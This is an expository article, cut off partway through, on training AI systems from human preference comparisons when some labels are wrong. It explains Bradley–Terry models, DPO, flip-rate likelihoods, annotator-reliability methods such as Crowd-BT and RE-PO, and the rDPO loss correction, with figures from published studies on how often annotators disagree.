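# Preference learning with noisy and mislabeled comparisons

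## Comparisons, the models trained on them, and the ways a label can be wrong

Preference learning trains an AI system on judgements of which of two outputs is better. It suits tasks where people can recognise quality more easily than they can define it with a rule, such as summarising a text, answering a question helpfully or refusing a request tactfully. Developers of language models use it to steer a model that already produces fluent text towards the outputs people want. Paid labelers, users or other AI models provide the judgements, and some of the judgements are wrong. A branch of machine learning studies how to train on such data without learning the mistakes.

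Each data point is a comparison, or preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two candidate outputs, and a label that records which output the evaluator judged better.

### Collecting comparisons

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) set an early pattern for collecting comparisons. The researchers hired freelancers, trained them on a shared set of summaries with feedback on some of their choices, and asked them to rate on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than another. Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but 10 to 20% of each labeler's questions came from a common pool, which let the researchers measure how often labelers agreed.

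In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt. A ranking of K outputs contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so nine outputs yield 36. This takes less labor than labeling each comparison separately, but one mistake can make several labels wrong. For example, a contractor who misreads the worst of nine outputs and ranks it first gets eight comparisons wrong.

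The procedure has changed little since. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of answers to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, using a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. One answer in each pair was written with access to facts about the participant and the other without. The researchers discarded 151 of 972 judgements because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. Few projects can afford many labels per pair; *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gives three annotators per item as an example of how sparse labels usually are. A mistake can't be outvoted when it is the only label, and even with three labels, two mistakes make a majority.

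### From a label to a loss

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs an assumption about how labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every output y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that evaluators prefer output A to output B with probability

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. Under this model, even evaluators who make no mistakes sometimes disagree. When two scores differ by 1, they choose the lower-scored output 27% of the time.

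A reward model is a network that learns these scores. Write d for the margin, the model's score for the output labeled better minus its score for the other. The probability that the model gives to the recorded label is σ(d), and maximum likelihood training minimises

loss = −log σ(d).

The loss is 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.69 at a margin of 0, and 3.05 at a margin of −3, where the model's ranking contradicts the label. After training the reward model, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring outputs, with a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the language model before this reinforcement learning.

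Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal: maximise the average reward minus β times the divergence from the reference model, where β sets the price of drifting. For any given reward, the language model π that best meets this goal has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each output, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that expression for the reward gives

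r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

The rescaling term Z(x) is a sum over all possible outputs, which nobody can compute in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only score differences, so it cancels. What remains is a margin in terms of the language model itself. With y_w for the output labeled better and y_l for the other,

d = β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)],

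and the DPO loss is again −log σ(d). Suppose the trained model gives the output labeled better four times the probability it had under the reference model, and gives the other output half. Then d = β log 8, or about 1.04 when β is 0.5.

### How hard a label pulls

The slope of −log σ(d) with respect to d is −σ(−d). Each comparison therefore pushes its own margin upwards with a force of σ(−d). In DPO the full gradient for one comparison is

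−β σ(−d) [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)],

which means that a training step raises the probability of the output labeled better, lowers that of the other, and scales both changes by the weight σ(−d). When the model agrees firmly with the label, at d = 4, the weight is 0.018. At d = 0 it is 0.5. At d = −4 it is 0.982.

When labels are right, this weighting is useful because it concentrates training on what the model has not yet learned. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the method without the weight could make the language model degenerate. But a wrong label also gets extra weight, especially on a clear pair. Suppose a well-trained model would have a margin of 4 on a clear pair under the correct label. Reversing the label makes the margin −4, which gives the flipped copy about 55 times the weight of the correct copy. For a close pair with a margin of 0.2, the flipped copy gets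 only 1.2 times the weight. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this weighting aggressive and warns that it can amplify noise.

They also worked out that if the true probability of a preference is P and labels flip at random at a rate ε, the model that minimises the expected DPO loss predicts P + ε(1 − 2P). This differs from P by 2ε|P − 1/2|, so the error is largest for the clearest pairs. At a flip rate of 20%, a 99% preference shrinks to 79%, while a 60% preference shrinks only to 56%.

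The 55-fold figure does not apply throughout training, though. DPO usually starts with the trained model identical to the reference model, so every margin is zero and every label, right or wrong, has the same gradient weight of 0.5. A flipped label becomes an outlier only after training on the other comparisons has made its margin negative. If the model has the capacity to memorise the flipped label, the margin then turns positive and the weight falls toward zero, but by then the model has already learned the wrong preference.

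### Five sources of wrong labels

A label can be "wrong" in quite different senses:

- Slip: the labeler prefers answer A and clicks on B.
- Close call: two summaries each leave out a different minor detail, and a careful labeler could go either way.
- Difference of taste: asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one labeler likes the 53-word answer and another the 356-word answer.
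- Systematic error: evaluators keep choosing the longer answer, even when the extra text only repeats the rest.
- Deliberate corruption: a labeler with a grudge against an airline marks down every answer favorable to it.

The necklace example comes from *Diverging Preferences*, in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read through pairs that annotators had disagreed on and sorted the causes. Disagreement over length played a part in 38% of the cases they examined in one dataset and 44% in another.

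Slips and close calls have standard mathematical forms. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) treats a slip as a random flip that reverses the label with probability ε, whatever the outputs contain, and a likelihood can model this process. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) considers both this model and a model of uncertainty, in which the evaluator picks the better output with probability σ(Δ/ω), where Δ is the true score difference and ω measures how unsure evaluators are. Under the uncertainty model, labels are wrong mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality. When ω = 1, it is the Bradley–Terry model, so ordinary training already expects these "wrong" labels.

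The other sources fit less well. Differences in taste violate the assumption that everyone shares one hidden score. Systematic errors depend on what the outputs contain and all point the same way, so more labels of the same kind only reinforce them. A saboteur can choose which comparisons to corrupt, and would benefit from choosing the clear ones.

Even this sorting assumes that every comparison has a right label, which Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Drawing on sixty years of survey research, they divide labels into genuine preferences, preferences that people construct on the spot, artifacts of the question or the interface, and "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no view but must choose. A non-attitude is not a reversed preference, because the person has no true preference to reverse.

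### How often evaluators disagree

Papers on noisy preferences often open with a noise rate of 20 to 40%. Much of that range comes from a table in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024), which lists a rate of 19–37% for human labels and attributes it to crowd workers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots. TheMT-Bench figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), where it is the rate at which human judges disagreed with each other. Pairs of judges agreed on 81% of first-turn votes when the researchers left out ties and on 63% when they counted them, so they disagreed on 19% and 37%. The judges were 58 people, mostly graduate students, whom the researchers considered experts and more skilled than the average crowd worker. The researchers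 did not check the votes against correct answers, so the range does not measure how many labels were wrong.

The measured rate of disagreement depends heavily on how disagreement is defined. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts labeled each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts picked at random disagreed 28.6% of the time, but 42.2% of the pairs had at least one dissenter. Figures vary even more for MultiPref, a public dataset with two crowd labels and two expert labels per pair. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences on 39% of its pairs. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, found that the two experts gave different answers 50.1% of the time. On the 2,885 pairs where the experts agreed with each other and the crowd workers did too, the two groups gave different answers on 23.6% but named opposite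 winners on only 9.2%. In the rest of that 23.6%, one group had called a tie.

Agreement between evaluators also depends on what they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% when they judged helpfulness separately and 66.53% when they judged safety separately. A good part of the disagreement about overall preference presumably came from people weighing the two qualities differently.

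*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and their crowdworkers. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement among human annotators, and *PrivacyAlign* (2026) reports 78.1% agreement on judgements of how AI agents handle private information.

| Year | Source | Who was compared | Disagreement |
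|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Labelers with each other | 28% |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Labelers who supplied the training data; a separate group | 27.4%; 22.7% |
| 2022 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 37% |
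| 2023 | Zheng and colleagues | Mostly graduate students, first turn | 19% without ties; 37% with ties |
| 2023 | *Safe RLHF* | Crowdworkers, on overall preference; helpfulness; safety | 38%; 31%; 33% |
| 2024 | Zhang and colleagues | Several annotators per pair, in MultiPref; HelpSteer2 | 39%; 24% of pairs |
| 2025 | *TaP* | Human annotators with each other | just over 20% |
| 2026 | *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | Experts with each other | 28.6% |
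| 2026 | *PrivacyAlign* | Annotators with each other | 21.9% |
| 2026 | Jha | Two experts on the same pair | 50.1% |
| 2026 | *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | The same person, three days apart | 32% |

### Why disagreement is not error

If every pair has a right answer and each labeler independently misses it with probability ε, two labelers disagree when exactly one of them errs, which happens with probability 2ε(1 − ε). A disagreement rate of 27% then corresponds to an error rate of about 16%. So even if all disagreement were error, the disagreement rate would overstate the flip rate.

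Now suppose that nobody errs, but every pair is a moderately close call on which evaluators prefer one output 84% of the time. Two labelers again disagree 27% of the time. They also disagree 27% of the time if 84% of labelers always prefer short answers and the other 16% always prefer long ones. We cannot distinguish these three cases by measuring how often two labelers agree, yet they call for different remedies.

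Repeating comparisons helps a little to separate taste from slips and close calls, because a person's taste should stay the same while the other two vary. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that people often disagree with themselves as well as with each other, and more often on close calls. Discussion is another test. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% of those they had discussed. Some of their disagreements were probably oversights that a colleague could point out, though people also defer to each other when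 they talk.

By the same arithmetic, a model can agree with labelers more often than they agree with each other. In the worlds above, two labelers agree 73% of the time, but a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a randomly chosen labeler 84% of the time. Zheng and colleagues observed this with GPT-4, which, excluding ties, agreed with their human judges 85% of the time, more often than the judges agreed with each other. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* therefore makes a common mistake when it calls the experts' 71.4% agreement a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels.

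Agreement between annotators does not prove that their labels are accurate. The AI annotators in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the human rate, but judges with a shared bias will agree on the biased answer. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of a list that each already contained. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7% of the time. These models are old, but the three more recent open-weight judges that Jha tested reversed their verdicts on 24 to 45% of pairs when he swapped the order of the answers. A single annotator's consistency does not prove accuracy either. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look perfectly reliable while measuring the wrong thing.

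### Five views of the problem

The methods that *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reviews mostly treat a bad label as a fault in an individual comparison, to average out, hold down or remove. Others think that this mistakes the problem. Researchers divide roughly into five views:

- Labels flip at random, at a rate that developers can estimate or tune, so the likelihood or the loss should allow for the flips.
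- Nobody knows which labels are wrong, so the loss should limit how hard any single comparison can pull.
- Wrong labels leave traces, such as a high loss during training, so developers should find the suspect comparisons and drop, down-weight or reverse them.
- Much apparent noise consists of close calls and differences of taste, which a model should represent and not repair.
- The errors that matter most are the systematic ones, which evaluators share and which corrections for random flips leave in place.

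## Putting a flip rate into the likelihood

Under the Bradley–Terry model, labeling mistakes are common on close pairs but very rare on clear ones. At a margin of 6, about one label in 400 is wrong, and at a margin of 10, about one in 22,000. Human labelers are unlikely to be that accurate, because they can hit the wrong button or mix up the two outputs on any pair, however obvious the answer. If such slips happen at a roughly constant rate, the model should include that rate.

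In an early example, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) assumed a 10% chance that a person answers uniformly at random, because the human error rate does not fall to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors averaged three to five seconds per query, so they could easily make mistakes.

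Without a flip rate, a single labeling mistake on a clear pair produces a large loss. At a margin of −10, the loss is about 10, roughly the combined loss on 14 pairs to which the model gives even odds. Training can reduce that loss only by shrinking the margin, which usually shrinks the margins of similar pairs too.

### Two steps from preference to label

Suppose that the evaluator's true preference follows Bradley–Terry, and that a slip then reverses the record with probability ε, whatever the outputs contain. The label "A is better" can come about in two ways. Either the evaluator prefers A and makes no slip, which has probability (1 − ε)σ(d), or the evaluator prefers B and slips, which has probability ε(1 − σ(d)). The sum is the flip likelihood:

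P(recorded label) = (1 − ε)σ(d) + ε(1 − σ(d)) = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d).

Christiano and colleagues' assumption is the same formula with ε = 0.05, because a random answer is right half the time:

0.9σ(d) + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 + 0.9σ(d).

The loss is −log[ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d)]. It works for a reward model, and Chowdhury and colleagues adapt it to DPO by using DPO's margin as d. The loss can never exceed −log ε, so at a flip rate ε of 5%, the mislabeled comparison that had a loss of 10 now has a loss of 3.

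With enough data and the right flip rate, this loss recovers the true preferences. For example, ordinary training shrinks the 99% preference to 79.4% when a fifth of labels are flipped. Under the flip likelihood, the best fit solves 0.2 + 0.6σ(d) = 0.794, which gives σ(d) = 0.99. If the developer wrongly assumes a 10% flip rate, the fitted preference is 87%. At an assumed 25%, no margin fits because the predicted probability cannot exceed 75%, so training pushes the margin up without limit.

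Chowdhury and colleagues object that the flip likelihood is biased, and they designed rDPO to avoid the bias. They call the likelihood biased because its average over random flips differs from the clean-label DPO loss, and because the log-odds of a noisy label differ from those of a clean one. Both points are correct, but neither difference moves the minimum of the loss when the flip rate is known, which weakens the objection to this loss.

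### How the pull of a label fades

In ordinary training a label pulls on its margin with weight σ(−d), which approaches 1 as the model contradicts the label more strongly. Differentiating the flip likelihood gives the weight

(1 − 2ε)σ(d)σ(−d) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d)].

As the model begins to contradict the label, the weight grows, peaks at d = −½ log[(1 − ε)/ε], and then shrinks. When the margin is far below zero, σ(d) is tiny and the denominator is close to ε, so the weight shrinks in proportion to σ(d). With ε = 0.1, the weight is 0.40 at a margin of 0, peaks at 0.50 near −1.1, and falls to 0.12 at −4 and 0.02 at −6.

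There is an equivalent form that is easier to interpret. Let c be the probability that a label is correct, given the model's current scores. By Bayes' rule,

c = (1 − ε)σ(d) / [ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(d)],

and the weight works out to c − σ(d). Before seeing the label, the model gives probability σ(d) to that preference; after seeing it, the probability should be c. A label therefore pulls exactly as hard as it ought to change the model's mind. At a margin of −4 and a flip rate of 10%, it raises the probability from 2% to 14%, and the weight is the difference.

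Including a flip rate in the likelihood doesn't help at the start of DPO, when every margin is zero and the loss gives flipped labels as much weight as correct ones. If the model then learns something false from the other comparisons, the loss gives less weight to the correct labels that contradict it.

### From one rate to a rate for each annotator

Copas proposed this model in 1988, long before anyone trained language models on comparisons. It was a logistic regression for yes-or-no outcomes in which either answer has the same constant chance of being misrecorded. Hung, Jou and Huang (2016), in *Robust mislabel logistic regression without modeling mislabel probabilities*, object that it gives less weight to every clear case, including the correctly labeled ones. The reduction is small. At a margin of +4 and a flip rate of 10%, a label has weight 0.016, compared with 0.018 in ordinary training.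 Their more important warning is that maximum likelihood is sensitive to a wrong model of the mislabeling, and the right one is rarely known.

Later versions let the flip rate vary. *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters (Long Version)* (2013) describes a model by Bootkrajang and Kabán that has a separate probability for each direction of error. In comparisons, separate probabilities for wrongly choosing the left output and wrongly choosing the right could capture a habit of clicking on the left.

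Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, gave each annotator a separate rate. Their model, Crowd-BT, ranks a fixed set of items, such as documents, from the comparisons of crowd workers. Annotator k has a reliability η_k, the probability of reporting the true preference, and

P(recorded label) = η_k σ(d) + (1 − η_k)σ(−d).

Crowd-BT uses the flip likelihood with ε = 1 − η_k, where η_k is the reliability of annotator k. A spammer who answers at random has a reliability of 0.5. The likelihood of each of the spammer's labels is then 0.5 whatever the scores are, so those labels don't affect the estimated scores. An annotator who misreads the instructions and always picks the worse item has a reliability of 0, and Crowd-BT reverses all of that person's labels.

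Chen and colleagues alternate between fitting the scores and fitting the reliabilities. The likelihood can have several peaks, so the starting point matters. They recommend first fitting the scores as if every annotator were fully reliable, which is sensible as long as annotators do better than chance on average. If many do not, a developer can first test each annotator on a few pairs with known answers. If no expert is available to supply the answers, they suggest using pairs that more than ten annotators have judged with at least 90% agreement.

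Without such a test, reliability means agreement with a ranking that comes from the annotators themselves. If most of them share an error, the few who avoid it look unreliable.

### Estimating the rate while training

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, bring annotator reliability to language models. They use expectation-maximization, a standard way of fitting a model in which something is hidden. Here the hidden thing is whether each label is correct. Training alternates between two steps:

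1. **Expectation.** For each label, compute the probability c that it is correct, using the current margin and the current reliability of its annotator: c = η_k σ(d) / [η_k σ(d) + (1 − η_k)σ(−d)].
2. **Maximization.** Train the language model on the loss −c log σ(d) − (1 − c) log σ(−d), which counts the label as correct with weight c and as reversed with weight 1 − c. Then set each annotator's reliability to the average c of that annotator's labels.

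Suppose an annotator with a current reliability of 0.9 has labeled three pairs, with margins of 3, 0 and −4. The probabilities that the labels are correct are 0.99, 0.90 and 0.14, and the new reliability is their average, 0.68. To save computation, RE-PO updates reliabilities after each batch, and in the main experiments it moves them a tenth of the way towards the batch average.

The loss of Cao and colleagues has gradient weight c − σ(d), the same as the flip likelihood, and this weight stays positive as long as c, the estimated reliability, is above one half. A suspect label therefore still pulls the model weakly towards the recorded preference, and any correction has to come from the other comparisons. This contradicts their explanation that when c is low, the second term of the loss dominates and turns training towards the true preference.

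The paper proves that the reliability estimates converge to the true values from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, under these conditions:

- The language model's preference probabilities already match the true ones exactly.
- Those probabilities are not all 50% on the annotator's pairs.
- Each update averages over the whole population of comparisons, not over a finite sample or batch.
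- The annotator's error rate does not depend on the pair, which is part of the model itself.

Under these conditions, the expected log-likelihood has a single peak as a function of η_k, and the updates converge to it. But the first condition, a perfectly calibrated model, assumes that most of the problem is already solved, since a developer who had such a model would not need to denoise the labels. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is idealized and that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to treat wrong labels as correct.

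They tested the estimates on copies of UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-judged comparisons, in which they reversed a known share of labels. The estimates followed the true reliabilities closely, both for one simulated annotator and for two with different error rates. This is encouraging, but they reversed the labels at random, as the model assumes.

With human labels, though, the estimated reliabilities depended on the starting value, which would not matter if the theorem held in practice. On MultiPref, which has 227 annotators, most estimates were close to 1, with a tail of much lower ones, but the main cluster moved closer to 1 as the researchers raised the starting value from 0.80 to 0.99. The starting value also affected the trained model, whose length-adjusted win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2 was 35.5% with a starting reliability of 0.9 and about 31% with 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99.

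Many datasets do not record who gave each label, so Cao and colleagues treated all labels in their main experiments as coming from one virtual annotator. This reduces RE-PO to the flip likelihood with a single estimated rate.

RE-PO can still single out odd labels in this setting. One prompt asked for the topic of a text about a Korean film, to be given only as a category number. Both answers gave the right number, but the one labeled better continued with a long series of invented problems, some with wrong solutions, while the other added a short explanation. RE-PO estimated a 3.7% chance that the label was correct. That estimate is probably fair, but preferring an answer because it is longer is not a random error.

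### Letting the rate depend on the pair

In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) argue that a constant flip rate is unrealistic because some pairs are harder to judge than others. Their method, FA-DPO, keeps the flip likelihood but estimates a separate flip probability for each pair, using logistic regression on six features. The features are the average and difference, across the two outputs, of length, log-probability under the language model, and DPO reward. After a warm-up, training alternates between the regression and the language model. When a pair's estimated flip probability exceeds one half, the gradient changes sign and the language model learns the reverse of the label.

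FA-DPO has two guarantees. If the flip probabilities are correct, its loss has the same minimum as ordinary training on clean labels. If the language model's preferences are correct, and the features are bounded and varied enough, gradient descent converges quickly to the correct flip probabilities. Each guarantee therefore assumes the other's conclusion. Xu and colleagues also treat the regression that predicts flip probabilities as a convex problem, but it is not convex in general. The likelihood is symmetric in the flip probability and the preference probability, so the loss levels off in the regression's score just as it does in the margin.

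In their experiments, they built a logistic model of flips from the same kinds of features and reversed every label to which it gave a flip probability of at least 0.8. When FA-DPO was given only the length features, its estimates had a correlation of 0.935 with the true flip probabilities. With 40% of the UltraFeedback labels wrong, a small language model trained with FA-DPO ranked 70.8% of clean test pairs correctly, against 51.9% for DPO. However, the flips came from the kind of logistic model that FA-DPO fits, so the test favors the method even with some of the features withheld. With no added flips, FA-DPO raised ranking accuracy from 68.2% to 73.1%, but the win rate was almost unchanged, at 66.9% against 67.0%.

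FA-DPO's features also limit which errors it can represent. All six stay the same if the two outputs swap places, so the regression can learn that labels are less reliable when lengths differ greatly, but not that evaluators favor the longer output.

### Flip rate or reward scale

A flip rate is hard to estimate because flips have nearly the same effect as smaller score differences when margins are small, and more flexible models make this problem worse. For a small margin d and flip rate ε, the flip likelihood is approximately 1/2 + (1 − 2ε)d/4. Multiplying all scores by 1 − 2ε, with no flips, gives the same approximation. Evaluators who slip 10% of the time therefore look much like careful evaluators who see every difference in quality as 20% smaller. The table compares how often each group picks the better output.

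| Margin | 10% flip rate | No flips, scores multiplied by 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| 6 | 89.8% | 99.2% |

Even if the margins were known, separating the two explanations by two standard errors would take about 33,000 labels at a margin of 1 and about 70 at a margin of 4. Chen and colleagues similarly observe that the label on a clear pair depends almost entirely on the annotator's reliability, while the label on a near-tie reveals nothing about it. Even a large dataset therefore gives little information about the flip rate if most of its pairs are close calls.

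Labels alone also can't rule out that the scores are backwards. Replacing ε with 1 − ε and reversing the sign of every score leaves every probability unchanged, so developers have to assume that the flip rate is below one half. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each comparison its own reliability, which leads to the same symmetry, and handles it by starting from an ordinary DPO fit, which assumes that no labels are flipped.

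Flip probabilities that vary by pair add further ambiguity. If they can depend on the margin, as in FA-DPO, they can have the same effect as a change in the reward scale, even on clear pairs. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a similar ambiguity in a model where a choice depends on the reward difference, how attentive the evaluator is, and a default leaning for each pair. For any rewards, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choice probabilities exactly. Identifying the right rewards therefore requires restrictions on attention and defaults, which a larger network or more labels of the same kind cannot replace.

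Even with a well-estimated flip rate, a developer does not know which labels are wrong. Luo and colleagues consider a single label that is equally likely to be flipped or not. Someone who knew the true margin d would still misjudge whether the label was flipped with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3.

Chowdhury and colleagues assume a known flip rate in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026), in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, estimate it more carefully, using 3,504 votes from materials scientists and physicists on which of two crystals had the flatter bands in a diagram of its electron energies. A reward network fits its training votes almost perfectly, so a flip rate measured on those votes comes out too low. RE-PO could underestimate label noise for the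 same reason, because it estimates reliability from the labels it trains on. Okabe and colleagues instead fitted the network on four fifths of the comparisons, froze it, and estimated the flip rate and the reward scale together on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been held out once.

Okabe and colleagues arrived at a flip rate of about 5%, although 21% of the votes disagreed with a hand-designed numerical score for flatness. In a separate test, ten experts judged the same 200 pairs, and 44 of the 45 pairings of experts disagreed less often than they would have if each expert had followed the score with independent errors. They conclude that the experts share a criterion that the score misses. The reward network can learn such a criterion, so votes that follow it do not count as flips, and votes that follow a shared mistake would not count either.

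## Correcting the loss so that random flips cancel on average

A developer who knows the flip rate can also keep the ordinary loss and add a correction, chosen so that the errors from flipped labels cancel out over many comparisons. The flip likelihood instead changes the probability that the model gives to each label. The idea of correcting the loss comes from the theory of yes-or-no classification with noisy labels.

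### Random flips in learning theory

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagined a customs officer learning to recognise smugglers by sight. The officer looks at each traveler, searches the luggage and records whether the traveler was a smuggler. Sometimes a search misses contraband, or someone has planted it on an innocent person. They assumed that every record is wrong with the same probability ε, whoever the traveler is. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits them with formalizing this simplest kind of label noise, which later became common in machine learning experiments.

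Suppose that a rule misjudges a share w of travelers. It disagrees with the record when the rule is wrong and the record is right, or the other way round, so its rate of disagreement is

w(1 − ε) + (1 − w)ε = ε + (1 − 2ε)w.

The correct rule disagrees with a share ε of the records, and every other rule disagrees with more, as long as ε is below one half. At one half the records contain no information, and above it the opposite of the correct rule fits best. So the officer can simply choose the rule with the fewest disagreements, without knowing ε. But flips make rules harder to tell apart, because they shrink the gap between the correct rule and one with error w from w to (1 − 2ε)w. With N candidate rules, the officer can be at least 1 − δ sure of choosing one with an error below w after

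2 ln(2N/δ) / [(1 − 2ε)²w²]

examples. The factor (1 − 2ε)² comes up again in the theory of comparisons.

Angluin and Laird also showed how to estimate the flip rate ε. On average, the correct rule disagrees with a share ε of the records, so the lowest disagreement rate among all the rules is an estimate of ε. This method does not work for preferences, because close calls would make the estimate too high and a network that memorises its labels would make it too low.

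The assumption that flips are random matters a great deal. In one example, 10% of items have a flip rate of 60% and the other 90% have a flip rate of 48%. The correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of all labels, while a rule that is wrong about the first group disagrees with only 47.2%, so the wrong rule fits the labels better. Deliberate errors are worse. Angluin and Laird cite a proof by Kearns and Li that if an adversary controls a share of the examples, no method can guarantee an error below that share.

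Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is also computationally intractable in general, even for some very simple kinds of rules, so practical methods minimise a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, instead. These methods need a correction because random flips change which model has the lowest logistic loss by pulling its predictions towards 50%, even though they don't change which rule has the fewest disagreements.

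### An unbiased loss for two classes

In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, found a correction that works for any bounded loss. Let ℓ(t, +) and ℓ(t, −) be the loss of a prediction t when the true label is positive or negative. Positive labels flip with probability ρ₊ and negative labels with probability ρ₋, and the two probabilities add up to less than one. The aim is a corrected loss m(t, ·) that uses only the recorded label but equals the clean loss on average. There is one condition for each true label:

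(1 − ρ₊) m(t, +) + ρ₊ m(t, −) = ℓ(t, +)

(1 − ρ₋) m(t, −) + ρ₋ m(t, +) = ℓ(t, −)

Multiply the first equation by 1 − ρ₋ and the second by ρ₊, then subtract. The terms in m(t, −) cancel, and the factor in front of m(t, +) is (1 − ρ₊)(1 − ρ₋) − ρ₊ρ₋, which simplifies to 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. Therefore

m(t, +) = [(1 − ρ₋) ℓ(t, +) − ρ₊ ℓ(t, −)] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋),

and m(t, −) is the same with the signs exchanged. The corrected loss takes the loss for the recorded label, subtracts some of the loss for the opposite label, and scales up the result.

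Natarajan and colleagues proved that a classifier trained this way performs nearly as well on clean labels as the best classifier in its class, whatever the data look like. Their bound on the gap includes a term for how well the class can fit random labels, multiplied by a factor that grows like 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋). This term shrinks quickly with more data for a simple class, but it is large for a network that can memorise random labels, so the bound is not very informative for large language models.

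In tests on small datasets with injected noise, the corrected logistic loss reached 98.5% accuracy on artificial points that a straight line could separate, even with 40% of labels flipped. Accuracy was lower on real data, such as a heart disease dataset with 270 cases, where it was 83% with 20% of labels flipped and 57% with 40% flipped. The latter figure is about what one would get by always guessing the more common class.

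### The same correction for comparisons

Chowdhury and colleagues, one of whom is Natarajan, applied the correction to DPO and called the result rDPO. A comparison also has two classes, "A is better" and "B is better", and they assumed that both flip at the same rate ε. Writing L(d) = −log σ(d) for the ordinary loss at margin d, the rDPO loss is

[(1 − ε)L(d) − εL(−d)] / (1 − 2ε).

To check that it equals the clean loss on average, let d be the margin under the true label. With probability 1 − ε the record is correct and the loss is the expression above. With probability ε the record is flipped, which reverses the sign of the margin, and the loss is [(1 − ε)L(−d) − εL(d)] / (1 − 2ε). In the average, L(d) has the coefficient

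[(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε) = 1,

and L(−d) has the coefficient

[−ε(1 − ε) + ε(1 − ε)] / (1 − 2ε) = 0.

Only the clean loss L(d) remains.

For example, if the margin is 2 and the flip rate is 20%, the clean loss is 0.13. rDPO gives −0.54 when the label is correct and 2.79 when it is flipped, so its average loss is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 ≈ 0.13, the same as the clean loss.

The logistic loss has a property that makes rDPO easier to understand. Because L(−d) = L(d) + d, the rDPO loss simplifies to

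L(d) − εd/(1 − 2ε).

So rDPO is ordinary DPO plus a constant bonus for each unit of margin in favor of the recorded label, which explains most of its strengths and weaknesses.

### How correct and flipped labels balance

The slope of this loss gives the weight with which a label pulls on its margin:

σ(−d) + ε/(1 − 2ε).

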